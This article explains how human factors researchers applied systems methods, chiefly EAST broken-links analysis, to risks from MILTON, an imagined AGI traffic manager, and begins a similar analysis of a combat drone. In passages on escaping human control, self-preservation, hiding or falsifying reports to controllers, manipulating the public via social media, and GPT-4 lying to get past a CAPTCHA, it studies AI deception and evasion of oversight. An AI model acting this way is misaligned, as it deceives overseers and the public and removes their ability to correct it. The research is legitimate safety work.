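# Sociotechnical systems ergonomics methods applied to risks from artificial general intelligence

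## Why human factors researchers took up artificial general intelligence

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) researchers study how people work with technology and design systems for safety, performance and wellbeing. They have long worked on cockpits, control rooms, military command and roads, and have developed methods for finding out how such systems go wrong. Since about 2019, a group led from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia, has proposed using those methods on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. The group treats the AGI as one agent in a network of people, organisations and machines. An analyst describes the network, supposes that a piece of information, a function or a control in it fails, and works out what would follow.

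### Human factors and the sociotechnical system

The first definition of HFE in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics* centres on "interactions among humans and other elements of a system". *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a history of the idea of human error, gives a wartime example. In 1942 a young psychology graduate, Alphonse Chapanis, joined a US Army Air Force medical laboratory and investigated why B-17 bombers crashed so often on landing. The flaps and the landing gear had identical switches, placed side by side, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. After Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one lever and a wedge on the other, the "pilot error" virtually disappeared, because the cause had been the cockpit's design.

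Later researchers also studied the sociotechnical system around the cockpit. A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and technology that together produce results none of them produces alone. HFE researchers call a dangerous result of this kind an emergent risk. It arises from interactions between the parts and can occur even when no part has failed.

Suppose a crash closes a motorway at half past eight in the morning. Navigation apps send most drivers down the same residential street because it is the quickest way round, and that street has a primary school on it. Several hundred cars arrive while children are walking to school, even though the apps work as their makers intended, the drivers obey the law and the school opens on time.

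Read and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jumbo jet is complicated, because engineers can take it apart, study the pieces and reassemble it. A system that includes people is complex, because they act on local knowledge, adapt to changes and respond to one another, so a small cause can have a large effect. This history also gave the field a reason to be wary of automation as a way to prevent accidents. The US road safety agency assigns 94% of crashes to the driver, and people use figures like that to justify replacing the driver with a machine. Read and colleagues note that accidents continue despite such measures, and sometimes because of them.

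### Checking parts and checking systems

Engineers commonly look for risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the components of a system or the steps of a process, writes down each way in which one of them could fail, and traces the effect. In a common version the analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies:

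risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

For the navigation app, an out-of-date map might score 4, 5 and 6, which multiply to 120, and the team would deal with it before a fault that scored 40. The crowded school street has no obvious row in this table, since every component worked correctly. An analyst could add one, but would have to think of the danger without any prompt from the procedure.

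*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) studies an imagined AGI that manages the roads of an Australian state. It criticises failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for looking at components, processes or failure modes in isolation. Formal risk assessments also tend to focus on the "sharp end", where a driver or pilot meets the hazard, and to neglect the managers, manufacturers and regulators further from it.

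A systems method begins by describing the whole system, including its purpose, who does each task, what information passes between them, and who has authority over whom. The analyst then asks what would happen if each item in the description failed. For the motorway closure, one question would be what happens if the council's record of school hours never reaches the companies that run the routing software, which the list of components did not prompt anyone to ask.

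This practice is in some tension with the theory behind it. Read and colleagues hold that complex systems are indivisible, yet a systems analyst still draws a system as boxes and lines and then supposes that they fail. The main advantage over FMEA is scope, since a message or a regulation can fail as well as a machine, and the consequences can run across several organisations. Strictly emergent dangers, which arise even when every box and line works properly, are harder to find this way.

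### From an essay to a funded project

Paul Salmon and Tony Carden, both then at the Sunshine Coast, and Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida made the case to general readers in January 2019, in The Conversation's *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. They expected trouble from competence more than from malice. An AGI with the job of preventing HIV might kill everyone who carries the virus; one with the job of slowing climate change might remove the people and technologies that cause it. Nothing malfunctions in either story, which is why they looked like cases for HFE. The remedy they proposed was a loop: model the controls that already exist in a system, model how an AGI would probably behave among them, find the gaps, design new controls, and run the model again. (They wanted controls on developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system around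 it.)

Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) later made a longer argument in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*. Their test case was Prometheus, a fictional AGI that a company team secretly builds in the opening story of physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. They considered what each of fifteen categories of HFE method could contribute to the design of such a system, and concluded that all fifteen could contribute, though some methods would need extending. This is a generous result from specialists assessing their own discipline's tools. The exercise was useful as an agenda, but it is weak evidence for any particular method because it considered only what the methods might do.

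The group also wanted to know what others had already done, so McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) carried out a systematic review, a literature search that follows rules fixed in advance so that others can repeat it. They published it as *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. On 26 August 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database, and found 136 records. After removing 39 duplicates, they screened the remaining 97 titles and abstracts, read 17 articles in full and kept 11. They found five more in the reference lists of those articles, for a total of 16.

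Half of the sixteen articles were philosophical discussions. Two examined whether existing risk standards or international law could cope with AGI, one surveyed public opinion, and five used some kind of model. The models included fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a disaster back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and an economic contest in which every entrant in the race to build AGI bears its costs but only the winner gains. McLean and colleagues complained that such formal modelling was scarce and that only three of the articles described what the AGI would actually do.

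The complaint about modelling deserves somewhat less weight because the review's sixteen articles can't show how much formal work on AI safety existed in 2020. The review included only journal articles in English. It excluded conference papers, preprints, books and reports, although the reviewers acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences. The search terms also required phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" or "strong AI", so the search would have missed a technical paper on unsafe behaviour in learning systems if the paper used none of those phrases.

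The other complaint is stronger, because most formal risk assessment methods can't start without a description of the tasks and goals involved, and the newer ones also need a description of the surrounding system. Somebody who knows only that an AGI is very intelligent can't supply these descriptions. To apply their methods before AGI existed, HFE researchers would have to invent an AGI in enough detail to analyse.

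The reviewers sorted the risks in the sixteen articles into six categories: an AGI removing itself from its owners' control, unsafe goals, unsafe development (including a race to be first), poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and existential risk. The categories mix causes with outcomes, since an unsafe goal could lead to an existential catastrophe. They have still had some influence. A December 2024 entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, features them as one of the repository's frameworks.

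The Australian Research Council, a government funding body, had already approved funding in December 2019 for a three-year project under Salmon to forecast the risks of AGI systems and identify the controls they would require. The University of the Sunshine Coast's press release *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows* gave the sum as A$460,522. The Australian Research Council's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) lists A$506,574.20, which is the same amount plus Australia's 10% goods and services tax, for a term from December 2020 to December 2023.

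The group used this grant to develop its hypothetical AGIs. Salmon describes two of them in his Future of Life Institute researcher profile, *Paul Matthew Salmon*. The Executor runs uncrewed combat aircraft, and MILTON manages road transport. The military system filled a gap identified in the review by McLean and colleagues, where none of the sixteen articles dealt with defence. A 2017 survey had found that nine of 45 active AGI projects had military connections.

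### What the researchers meant by AGI

The group defines AGI inconsistently. For the review, McLean and colleagues used "AGI" for non-human agents with human-level intelligence and above, but they introduced it as expected to exceed human intelligence in every respect. They also cited an older definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which sets no human benchmark. In the road study, the AGI has a broad range of abilities and performs many cognitive tasks much as humans do, "arguably exceeding human capability". The most extreme definition is on the project's University of the Sunshine Coast web page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, where an AGI can do every intellectual task a human can, improves itself, and has its own worries and feelings.

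These differences matter for risk analysis. A machine about as capable as a competent official raises questions about supervision and division of labour that HFE researchers have handled before, but one that exceeds people in every respect and rewrites its own goals may not keep to the role the analyst assigned it. The reviewers recognised at least part of this problem. They found overlapping terms in the literature (artificial superintelligence, strong AI, powerful general artificial intelligence) and no agreed definition. They suggested that experts settle the vocabulary through Delphi studies, which use repeated rounds of questionnaires to move a panel towards agreement.

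### Ten researchers and a disputed premise

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, ten HFE researchers published separate answers to three questions: what are the main risks of AGI, which HFE concepts are critical to its development and use, and how can HFE help make it safe, ethical and usable? Each wrote alone, and the guideline of 500 words for all three answers was not enforced. Salmon collected the answers and wrote the introduction and summary, and the authors allowed only minor corrections to the answers. This preserved disagreements that joint drafting would probably have removed.

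The sharpest objection came from Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University, who studies teams of humans and machines and denied that AGI is possible. Cooke argued that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that engineers can no more replicate a human in an AGI than a human can replicate a dog's sense of smell. Cooke also thought the attempt a waste of time when narrow AI could take over dull, dirty or dangerous work. Cooke added that even a true AGI would carry the same sort of risk as guns, planes or social media, depending on how people used it.

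Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, did not rule out AGI arriving one day but worried far more about people who think it already has. Some Tesla drivers had climbed into the back seat because the car seemed able to drive itself. Cummings expected that somebody would similarly come to trust ChatGPT after it was right about a lotion for an itch, and then die from following its medical advice. Trusting a narrow system too much is dangerous even without AGI.

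Read, Salmon and Hancock feared that AGI could cause existential harm, but in different ways. Gemma Read imagined an AGI that sets out to solve the world's problems, concludes that humans are the cause, and acts on that conclusion. She also feared a comfortable future in which people lose purpose because nothing difficult remains for them to do. Salmon worried that an AGI could cause catastrophe simply by doing what its designers built it to do. Hancock worried about a paradox of autonomy, in which developers promise people more autonomy but people end up with less as machines gain more.

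Salmon's summary nonetheless reports a clear consensus that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's answer. Seven of the ten invited authors had co-written the Prometheus paper or the 2021 review, and the two who resisted the premise, Cooke and Cummings, were among the other three. We can't infer from ten invited authors how opinion divides across HFE, but the pattern suggests that the programme's starting assumption was less settled in the discipline than within the programme's own group.

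There was less disagreement about timing, at least among those who thought AGI possible. Scott McLean, once a sceptic, had changed his mind after seeing the new chatbots but still thought AGI was a long way off. Neville Stanton saw the likely delay as HFE's best chance to influence AGI's design. In their road study, McLean and colleagues cite estimates that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2070, and they set their imagined system around 2050. Those estimates come from publications of 2011 and 2016, before large language models, although McLean and colleagues also mention the claim that GPT-4 was showing early signs of general intelligence.

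General-purpose systems came sooner than that. By late 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether they count as AGI depends on which definition above one uses. Risk management has lagged behind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whose authors include Jessica Newman, Malcolm Murray and Robert Trager, warns that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones.

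## Mapping an AGI traffic manager with EAST and breaking its links

In their road study, McLean and colleagues used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to model the road system around MILTON, their imagined AGI. EAST describes a system as three linked networks of tasks, agents and information. HFE researchers had already used it on air traffic control, submarine control rooms and military command. To identify risks, McLean and colleagues used EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL), in which the analyst removes the links one at a time and records what would happen if the information failed to arrive.

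### Inventing MILTON

MILTON stands for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. In the scenario, the state government owns the system. Some vehicles drive themselves by 2050, but others still need a driver for some or all of the journey. MILTON controls the autonomous vehicles, intelligent road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems. It can also reach people through apps, radio, news and social media. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

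The government gives MILTON four goals. The safety goal is fewer crashes, injuries and deaths. The efficiency goal is less congestion, shorter journeys and better freight movement. The environmental goal covers emissions, air pollution and natural resources, and the economic goal is a cheaper transport system that supports growth.

The researchers developed this scenario in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which functions in today's road system an AGI could take over. In the other two, they arranged MILTON's purposes, functions and equipment in an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram used in work domain analysis, which the next section covers. They drew on an existing model of how Australian organisations control the roads and on their own experience of road safety research. They also discussed privacy, fairness and whether the public would trust MILTON, and noted possible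 consequences. They used these notes in the later risk assessment, so they already had some dangers in mind when they began breaking links.

HFE researchers call a description like this an envisioned world. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, used the technique to design software for future human spaceflight. They repeat four warnings from earlier work by Woods and Dekker:

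- Plurality: a new technology could change the work in several different ways, and the analyst may picture only one of them.
- Lack of grounding: the imagined system can contradict what researchers know about how technology changes people's work.
- Underspecification: the description leaves out much of what working in that future would involve.
- Overconfidence: advocates expect the consequences they predicted, and no others.

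Miller and Feigh advise designers to start with the work and add the technology afterwards, because many constraints on the work will still apply in the future. A crew on Mars, for example, will have to wait for messages from Earth whatever software it uses. MILTON's designers could rely on similar constraints for the roads, since a city in 2050 will presumably still have pedestrians, ambulances and a rush hour. But nobody could observe how a machine like MILTON plans or what it reports to its supervisors, so the team based this half of the description on the AGI literature and their own judgement. They also described only one MILTON. If several companies ran competing traffic AGIs, both the networks and the list of risks would be different.

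### Three networks

Six of the study's eight authors drew the EAST networks in a two-day workshop, and the other two reviewed them. Each network consists of nodes connected by directed links, so a link from the police to MILTON is separate from a link from MILTON to the police.

The task network has five nodes, which together contain 37 smaller tasks. Road system operations and road system monitoring concern the traffic. AGI system operations and AGI system management concern MILTON, and the fifth node is managing public relations. The team linked two tasks if they happened together or in sequence, or if one influenced or depended on the other. In the scenario, people monitor only AGI system management.

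The social network shows who or what does the tasks. EAST analysts count organisations and machines as agents along with people, so the 33 agents include cyclists, insurers, the state government, cameras, social media and MILTON.

The information network has 41 nodes, each a kind of information that the tasks need. Many are familiar to any traffic engineer, such as trip data, road conditions, complaints and infringements. Others exist only because an AGI is in charge, including MILTON's plans, its awareness, and its "imagination" (its simulations of different courses of action). Links connect related pieces of information. Road conditions, for instance, are linked to 22 of the other 40 nodes.

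### Measuring the networks

EAST analysts use standard measures from network science to find the nodes that matter most. The simplest measure describes the whole network. Suppose there are N nodes. Each can send a link to each of the N − 1 others, so the largest possible number of links is N(N − 1), as Thomas Hills explains in the textbook chapter *Network Metrics*. If the network has E links, then

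density = E / (N(N − 1))

MILTON's five tasks could have 5 × 4 = 20 links. The team drew 15, which gives a density of 15/20 = 0.75.

Four other measures describe a single node:

out-degree centrality = links leaving the node / (N − 1)

in-degree centrality = links arriving at the node / (N − 1)

closeness centrality = (N − 1) / total of the shortest distances from the node to all the others

betweenness centrality = pairs of other nodes whose shortest route runs through the node / ((N − 1)(N − 2))

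The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest route from one to the other. In the last formula, (N − 1)(N − 2) is the number of ordered pairs that the other nodes can form. Tiago Peixoto specifies the same divisor for directed networks in a correction to network analysis software. If a pair has several shortest routes, each node is credited with the fraction of those routes that pass through it.

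The researchers called a node "key" if its score was at least the network's mean plus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The five tasks scored as follows.

| Task | Out-degree | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI system operations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Manage public relations | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Road system operations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.041 |
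| Road system monitoring | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.000 |
| AGI system management | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.000 |
| Threshold for "key" | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.190 |

Road system operations links directly to three of the four other tasks and is two steps from the fourth, so its out-degree is 3/4 = 0.75 and its closeness is 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.80. AGI system operations is credited with three of the twelve ordered pairs of other tasks, so its betweenness is 3/12 = 0.25. The average out-degree is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the threshold is 1.00, which two tasks reach. AGI system operations is key on all four measures, and managing public relations is key on out-degree and closeness.

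These sums are correct, but the scores depend heavily on how the team drew the network. The team kept the tasks broad so that the broken-links step would stay manageable. Its rule for linking them was also generous, because almost any two jobs in running a road system influence each other somehow. McLean and colleagues interpret the density of 0.75 as tight coupling between the tasks, so that poor monitoring, for example, would quickly disrupt road operations. That may well be true, but a network of the 37 smaller tasks could have had a very different density and different key tasks, even with MILTON and the roads unchanged.

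The study reports 546 links among 33 agents in the social network, a density of 0.51, and 433 links among 41 items in the information network, a density of 0.27. It identifies personal apps, police and social media as the key agents. The key pieces of information it identifies are AGI behaviour, incidents, road user behaviour, MILTON's objective functions (the goals it works towards) and the options MILTON generates.

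It isn't clear how the four measures were combined into one list. The list includes AGI behaviour, which passes all four thresholds, and objective functions, which pass only the out-degree threshold. Imagination passes two thresholds but is missing from the list.

### Breaking the links

*Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (Stanton and Harvey, 2017) introduced the broken-links step. Many older methods begin with a list of the types of error a person can make. Stanton, who later worked on MILTON, and Harvey suggested looking instead for information that fails to get through. They saw this failure in two accidents that could be blamed on the crews. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, because the crew on the bridge had no indication of the doors' position. In the Kegworth air disaster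 of 1989, the pilots shut down the wrong engine because the aircraft's displays did not show them clearly which one was on fire.

They tried the idea on a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that a ship's crew can practise against them. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the water accurately. After one hit the sea in 2000, the navy raised the minimum height, then raised it again after less experienced pilots joined the programme.

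Stanton and Harvey built their networks from interviews with an expert and from official documents. They found seven agents with 19 links, ten tasks with 12 links, and 25 pieces of information. For each link between agents or tasks, they listed the information that should pass along it and considered what would happen if each item didn't arrive. The 31 links produced 137 risks. In one, the duty holder, who is accountable for the risk to life, doesn't tell the pilots the boundaries for flight operations, so they don't know those boundaries or which risks to report. Each risk also has a mitigation, in this case to make the boundaries clear. Many of the mitigations, including this one, just restate the risk as an instruction.

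The most interesting result is that a safety measure for the pilot moved the danger to the frigate's crew. A higher minimum height protects the pilot, but the jet no longer behaves like a sea-skimming missile, so the crew trains for the wrong attack. An analysis of the aircraft alone could easily miss this. However, Stanton and Harvey also mention the damage to training in their background account of the exercise, before they break any links. Their analysis lists the problem in a table, but they may not have discovered it that way.

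They left the links between pieces of information intact because, in their view, information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it. They also warned that an analyst can't know whether a network is complete and should assume it isn't.

The MILTON team followed the same procedure. Four of the researchers first combined the networks into what EAST analysts call composite networks, which list the information that should pass along each link between two tasks or two agents. One analyst then supposed that each listed item was missing and wrote down an outcome. A second analyst reviewed the results, and then the rest of the team did. In one entry, drivers of semi-autonomous cars do not receive traffic status from MILTON, so they plan their trips badly and the road system becomes less efficient.

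The analysts left out two steps that other users of the method had included. Their published tables have no mitigations, and McLean and colleagues leave the development of controls to further research. They also didn't rate the risks. *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach* (Lane, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) studied Dream Market, an illegal online marketplace, to find out how police might disrupt it. It identified 802 possible broken links and rated the impact of 388 as low and 312 as medium, leaving 102 as high. Police could start with those 102, but without ratings MILTON's designers would have to give a missing budget figure the same weight as a missing set of AGI plans.

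### The 363 risks

The MILTON analysis produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. One researcher sorted them into categories and another checked the sorting. A risk could belong to more than one category, so the figures below add up to 488.

| Category | From tasks | From agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
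| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total of 363 risks depends on how finely the analysts divided the system, so it doesn't measure how dangerous MILTON is. If they had split "crash/injury data" into two items, every link that carries it would have produced two risks. MILTON's 15 task links gave 141 risks, more than nine per link. The Hawk study, which covered a naval exercise in which a jet had crashed into the sea, got 137 from 31 links, or between four and five per link. This difference doesn't mean that MILTON's links are twice as hazardous.

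The proportions depend on the same choices, but they do show that the method tends to find ordinary failures of a traffic system, which make up most of the entries. If nobody passes on crash data, hazards, road conditions or maintenance needs, the roads become more dangerous or more congested. These failures don't require an AGI, and some already happen. McLean and colleagues point out that police crash reports often contain what a court needs but omit information that would help prevent future crashes.

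McLean and colleagues also recorded whether each missing message would hinder improvements to MILTON, to the road system or to both. Of the 141 task risks, 56 affected MILTON, 23 the road system and 62 both. For the agent risks, the figures were 12, 163 and 46. They treat this as a core finding because an AGI that learns from incomplete records could draw the wrong conclusions and act on them across a whole state. They concede it may seem obvious that missing data would harm MILTON's performance. The more useful result is the list of records MILTON would need and who holds them.

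The 73 public relations risks are more surprising, and McLean and colleagues say earlier research on AGI risk had not identified them. If MILTON doesn't tell people how well it is meeting its goals, the public may lose trust and the government may remove it. This is a risk to the project, but the public's ability to get rid of a machine it distrusts is also a safeguard. The categories don't separate harm to MILTON's programme from harm to people.

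Only 21 of the 363 risks, about 6%, involve MILTON leaving human control, and three involve self-preservation, the dangers most people associate with AGI. These figures count the places in the networks where the analysts thought a missing message could lead to those outcomes. The researchers didn't estimate probabilities, so the low counts don't show that the outcomes are unlikely.

### From a missing message to an AGI out of control

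A broken link directly shows only that someone or something lacks a piece of information. The analyst has to supply the rest of the risk scenario. The table below separates these two parts for three of MILTON's risks.

| Missing information | What the break implies | What the analysts added |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and injury data, from MILTON to vehicle manufacturers | Manufacturers design cars without MILTON's crash records | Cars fail to protect their occupants any better |
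| Objective functions, from AGI system management to AGI system operations | MILTON runs without the goals that its managers meant it to have | MILTON may choose functions of its own and leave its operators' control |
| Explanation or justification, from MILTON to its controllers | Controllers don't know why MILTON acted as it did | Controllers mistrust MILTON and miss its best ideas, and MILTON may begin to be dishonest |

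In the crash data example, the analysts assumed only that manufacturers would have used the records and had no equally good source elsewhere. An engineer at a car company could confirm or deny both assumptions.

The objective functions example needs a much bigger assumption. A machine that receives no goals might stop, ask for instructions or carry on with yesterday's goals. The analysts chose a fourth possibility, in which it picks its own goals and escapes control to pursue them. Nothing in the network makes this outcome more likely than the others. The analysts already knew of escape from control as a category of risk from the literature review by McLean and colleagues. In discussing MILTON, they also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop certain sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding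 deactivation, because they help with almost any main goal. Whether or not the thesis is right, it comes from an argument about intelligent agents, not from EAST.

In the explanation example, even the direction of cause and effect is doubtful. The lack of explanations might make MILTON dishonest, but it seems at least as likely that MILTON would stop explaining itself because it was already dishonest.

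The exercise is still useful to designers, who can do little with a general fear that an AGI might escape control. The MILTON analysis lists messages that the controllers would need, including MILTON's plans, behaviour, awareness and imagined scenarios, and McLean and colleagues therefore call for "explainable" situation awareness. A designer can then ask how each message would reach the controllers and how they would notice if it stopped. The method helps analysts connect a danger they already suspect to a specific part of the system, but it provides much weaker evidence that the danger exists.

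A broken link also doesn't identify the cause of the failure. MILTON's crash figures might fail to reach its controllers because a cable is cut, because a programmer forgot to include them, or because MILTON hides figures that make it look bad. McLean and colleagues explicitly allow for both intentional and unintentional failures. One entry can cover all three causes, and the controllers lack the same knowledge in each case, but the remedies differ. A second cable would help if the first were cut, but not if MILTON were hiding the figures, since it could leave them out of both.

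### MILTON's place in its own network

The social network's reported total of 546 links contradicts the stated rule for including them. McLean and colleagues say that they included only links between MILTON and other agents, and left out those between, for instance, drivers and the government. Each of the 32 other agents could have one link to MILTON and one from it, which makes 64 links at most.

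The scores for individual agents don't settle how many links the network has. Multiplying an agent's out-degree by 32 gives its number of outgoing links, and the same calculation with in-degree gives its incoming links. MILTON has 19 outgoing links and 12 incoming ones. Personal apps have 27 outgoing links, at most one of which can go to MILTON. Across all 33 agents, the outgoing links add up to 584, and so do the incoming ones. These totals should match because every link leaves one node and arrives at another, so the table of scores is consistent on this point. But 584 differs from 546 and is far from 64, and it would give a density of 0.55 instead of 0.51.

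The most likely explanation is that the team drew a full network of 33 agents, calculated the scores from it, and then broke only the links that involved MILTON. This would fit their reported limitation that they couldn't identify risks arising between other agents. If so, the contradiction wouldn't affect the list of 222 agent risks, because those risks come from the information on MILTON's links and not from the centrality scores. The published account doesn't explain the difference, so this explanation is uncertain.

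The contradiction weakens the conclusions about the network's shape even more. McLean and colleagues describe a density of 0.51 as high and compare it with Lane and colleagues' study of Dream Market, where networks of 12 or 13 agents had densities between 0.20 and 0.26. They argue that MILTON's figure is more striking because density usually falls as a network grows. If the network held only MILTON's links, its density could not exceed 64/1,056, or about 0.06, which would make it sparser than the Dream Market networks.

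The comparison would be unreliable even with the right number, partly because density depends on network size. Hills gives the example of people who can each maintain about 100 relationships. In a group of 100, they all know each other and the density is about 1. In a group of 1,000, it is about 0.1, even though each person still has about 100 relationships. Lane and colleagues also derived their links from screenshots of a real website, whereas the MILTON team had to imagine theirs.

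MILTON's scores are the strangest result. In the published table it isn't a key agent on any of the four measures, even though it manages the whole road system and would be at the centre of a network made up only of its own links.

| Agent | Out-degree | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILTON | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Personal apps | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.054 |
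| Police | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.042 |
| Social media | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.035 |
| Threshold for "key" | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.030 |

Personal apps and the police pass every threshold, and social media passes three. Only four agents have fewer incoming links than MILTON: manually driven vehicles, local council officers, and MILTON's controllers and maintainers. The controllers receive information from nine agents and the maintainers from five. If the network is roughly accurate, the people who supervise MILTON would have few ways to check its information about the roads against other sources. This seems a more important finding than the prominence of personal apps, but McLean and colleagues don't develop it.

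MILTON's low scores probably reflect the limits of the measures rather than a lack of power. Degree centrality counts links and ignores what they carry, so a link MILTON uses to steer every autonomous vehicle in the state counts as much as one a pedestrian uses to complain about a crossing. An agent can have enormous power through a few links, and someone who used these scores to decide where to concentrate safety work might overlook the AGI.

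McLean and colleagues conclude that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and would have to influence them through apps and the media. (This is another sign that the network included more than MILTON's own links, since these road users would otherwise have had no links at all.) They support this conclusion by saying that social media, the media and personal apps had the highest closeness scores, but in their table the police come second, ahead of both kinds of media.

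Two smaller errors do not affect any conclusion. The scores for the information network imply 443 links, not 433, and 443 also matches the density of 0.27. The codes for learning and improvement add up to 221 agent risks, not 222.

### When the message arrives

EAST-BL has one rule for generating risks, which is to suppose that a piece of information is not passed on. This rule alone doesn't lead the analyst to consider what happens if the information is false, or if it is correct but someone uses it to cause harm.

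Suppose MILTON's crash figures look bad for March. If it sends nothing, the controllers can see that a report is missing and ask for it. If it sends false figures that look normal, they have no reason to ask. False figures are probably more dangerous, but the link still works, so the analyst has no broken link to examine. An analyst could think of false reports without the method, or stretch the rule by treating a false report as the absence of a true one. But then the idea comes from the analyst's alertness, which a systematic procedure is supposed to supplement.

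One of McLean and colleagues' own examples does not fit the rule. To show that signs of worrying behaviour have already appeared, they cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 persuaded a person to help it pass a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a human with a vision impairment. The person received the message, and the problem was that it was untrue.

The rule also doesn't cover harmful use of correct information. In their discussion, McLean and colleagues imagine MILTON deciding that human drivers are the main obstacle to safe roads. It could run a social media campaign about the poor safety record of older cars, lobby the government, influence insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads unpleasant for anyone who drives. Eventually it might recommend abolishing the road system, since roads kill people, cost money and pollute. These dangers follow fairly naturally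 from MILTON's goals rather than from a broken link. The campaign would succeed best with every link intact, because MILTON would need good data about drivers and working connections to the media, the government and the insurers.

The networks helped a little here by drawing the team's attention to apps and social media as MILTON's route to the people it couldn't control directly. But the team noticed this by looking at the map, and relied on its general knowledge of AI risk to get from there to manipulation.

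An analyst could extend the method by also asking, for each link, what would happen if the information were false, late, or sent to the wrong agent, and what a receiver with bad goals could do with it. Each question would add entries to an already long list, and the last one requires some theory of the AGI's goals. Stanton and Harvey suggested a different extension, to failures of several links at once, which a later section discusses.

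### What the researchers say they left out

McLean and colleagues acknowledge that the study depends on an imagined system and that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They defend this on the grounds that some of them developed EAST, that they have long experience in road safety, and that no experts on AGI traffic management exist because nobody is building such a system.

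The last point is true but doesn't quite excuse the omission. Traffic controllers could have checked the half of the networks that describes roads, and machine learning engineers could have questioned the half that describes MILTON. Lane and colleagues did something similar with Dream Market, asking two specialists from Australian criminal intelligence organisations to review their analysis. Outside reviewers would also have been more likely to notice that 33 agents can't have 546 links if all the links involve MILTON. A later section covers the evidence on the separate question of whether another team would have found the same risks.

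The researchers name two other gaps. They didn't consider what might happen if MILTON had internet access, where attackers could reach it and it could gather large amounts of data for unintended purposes. They explain that they were interested in the effects of missing information, not in how it travels. This is a large exclusion because, in their scenario, MILTON communicates through apps and social media.

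McLean and colleagues also left out interactions between agents other than MILTON. A dispute between the police and the insurers over access to crash data, for example, could change what MILTON learns without appearing on any of its links. They accept that they may therefore have missed emergent risks, and describe the 363 risks they identified as "only a sub-set" of those possible.

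## Work domain analysis of an AGI combat drone

McLean and colleagues described the future road system with work domain analysis (WDA), the first stage of the cognitive work analysis framework, before they drew MILTON's networks. In WDA, the analyst links a system's purposes, functions and physical objects in a diagram called the abstraction hierarchy. The same eight researchers used the hierarchy more directly to study the Executor, their imagined AGI for uncrewed combat aircraft. They applied Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes (WDA-BN), in which the analyst assumes that a purpose, function or object in the hierarchy has failed, then works out the consequences.

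### Five levels, from purpose to equipment

The hierarchy comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding* explains it with a bicycle, whose purpose is to move its rider around. The bicycle moves when its wheels turn, and the wheels turn because the pedals and chain carry motion to them. Repeatedly asking why the chain is there leads up the hierarchy to the purpose, and repeatedly asking how the bicycle achieves that purpose leads back down to the chain.

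HFE researchers now use a version that also suits organisations. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, a study of an elite netball organisation, defines this version's five levels roughly as they appear below. The drone entries are invented.

| Level | What it contains | Invented entry for a combat drone |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists, and outside limits on it | Defend a city against missile attack |
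| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress towards the purpose | Few missiles get through; few civilians come to harm |
| Purpose-related functions | What the system must do to achieve its purpose | Tell military targets from civilian ones |
| Object-related processes | What the equipment can do | Record heat images of the ground |
| Physical objects | Equipment and other resources | Infrared camera |

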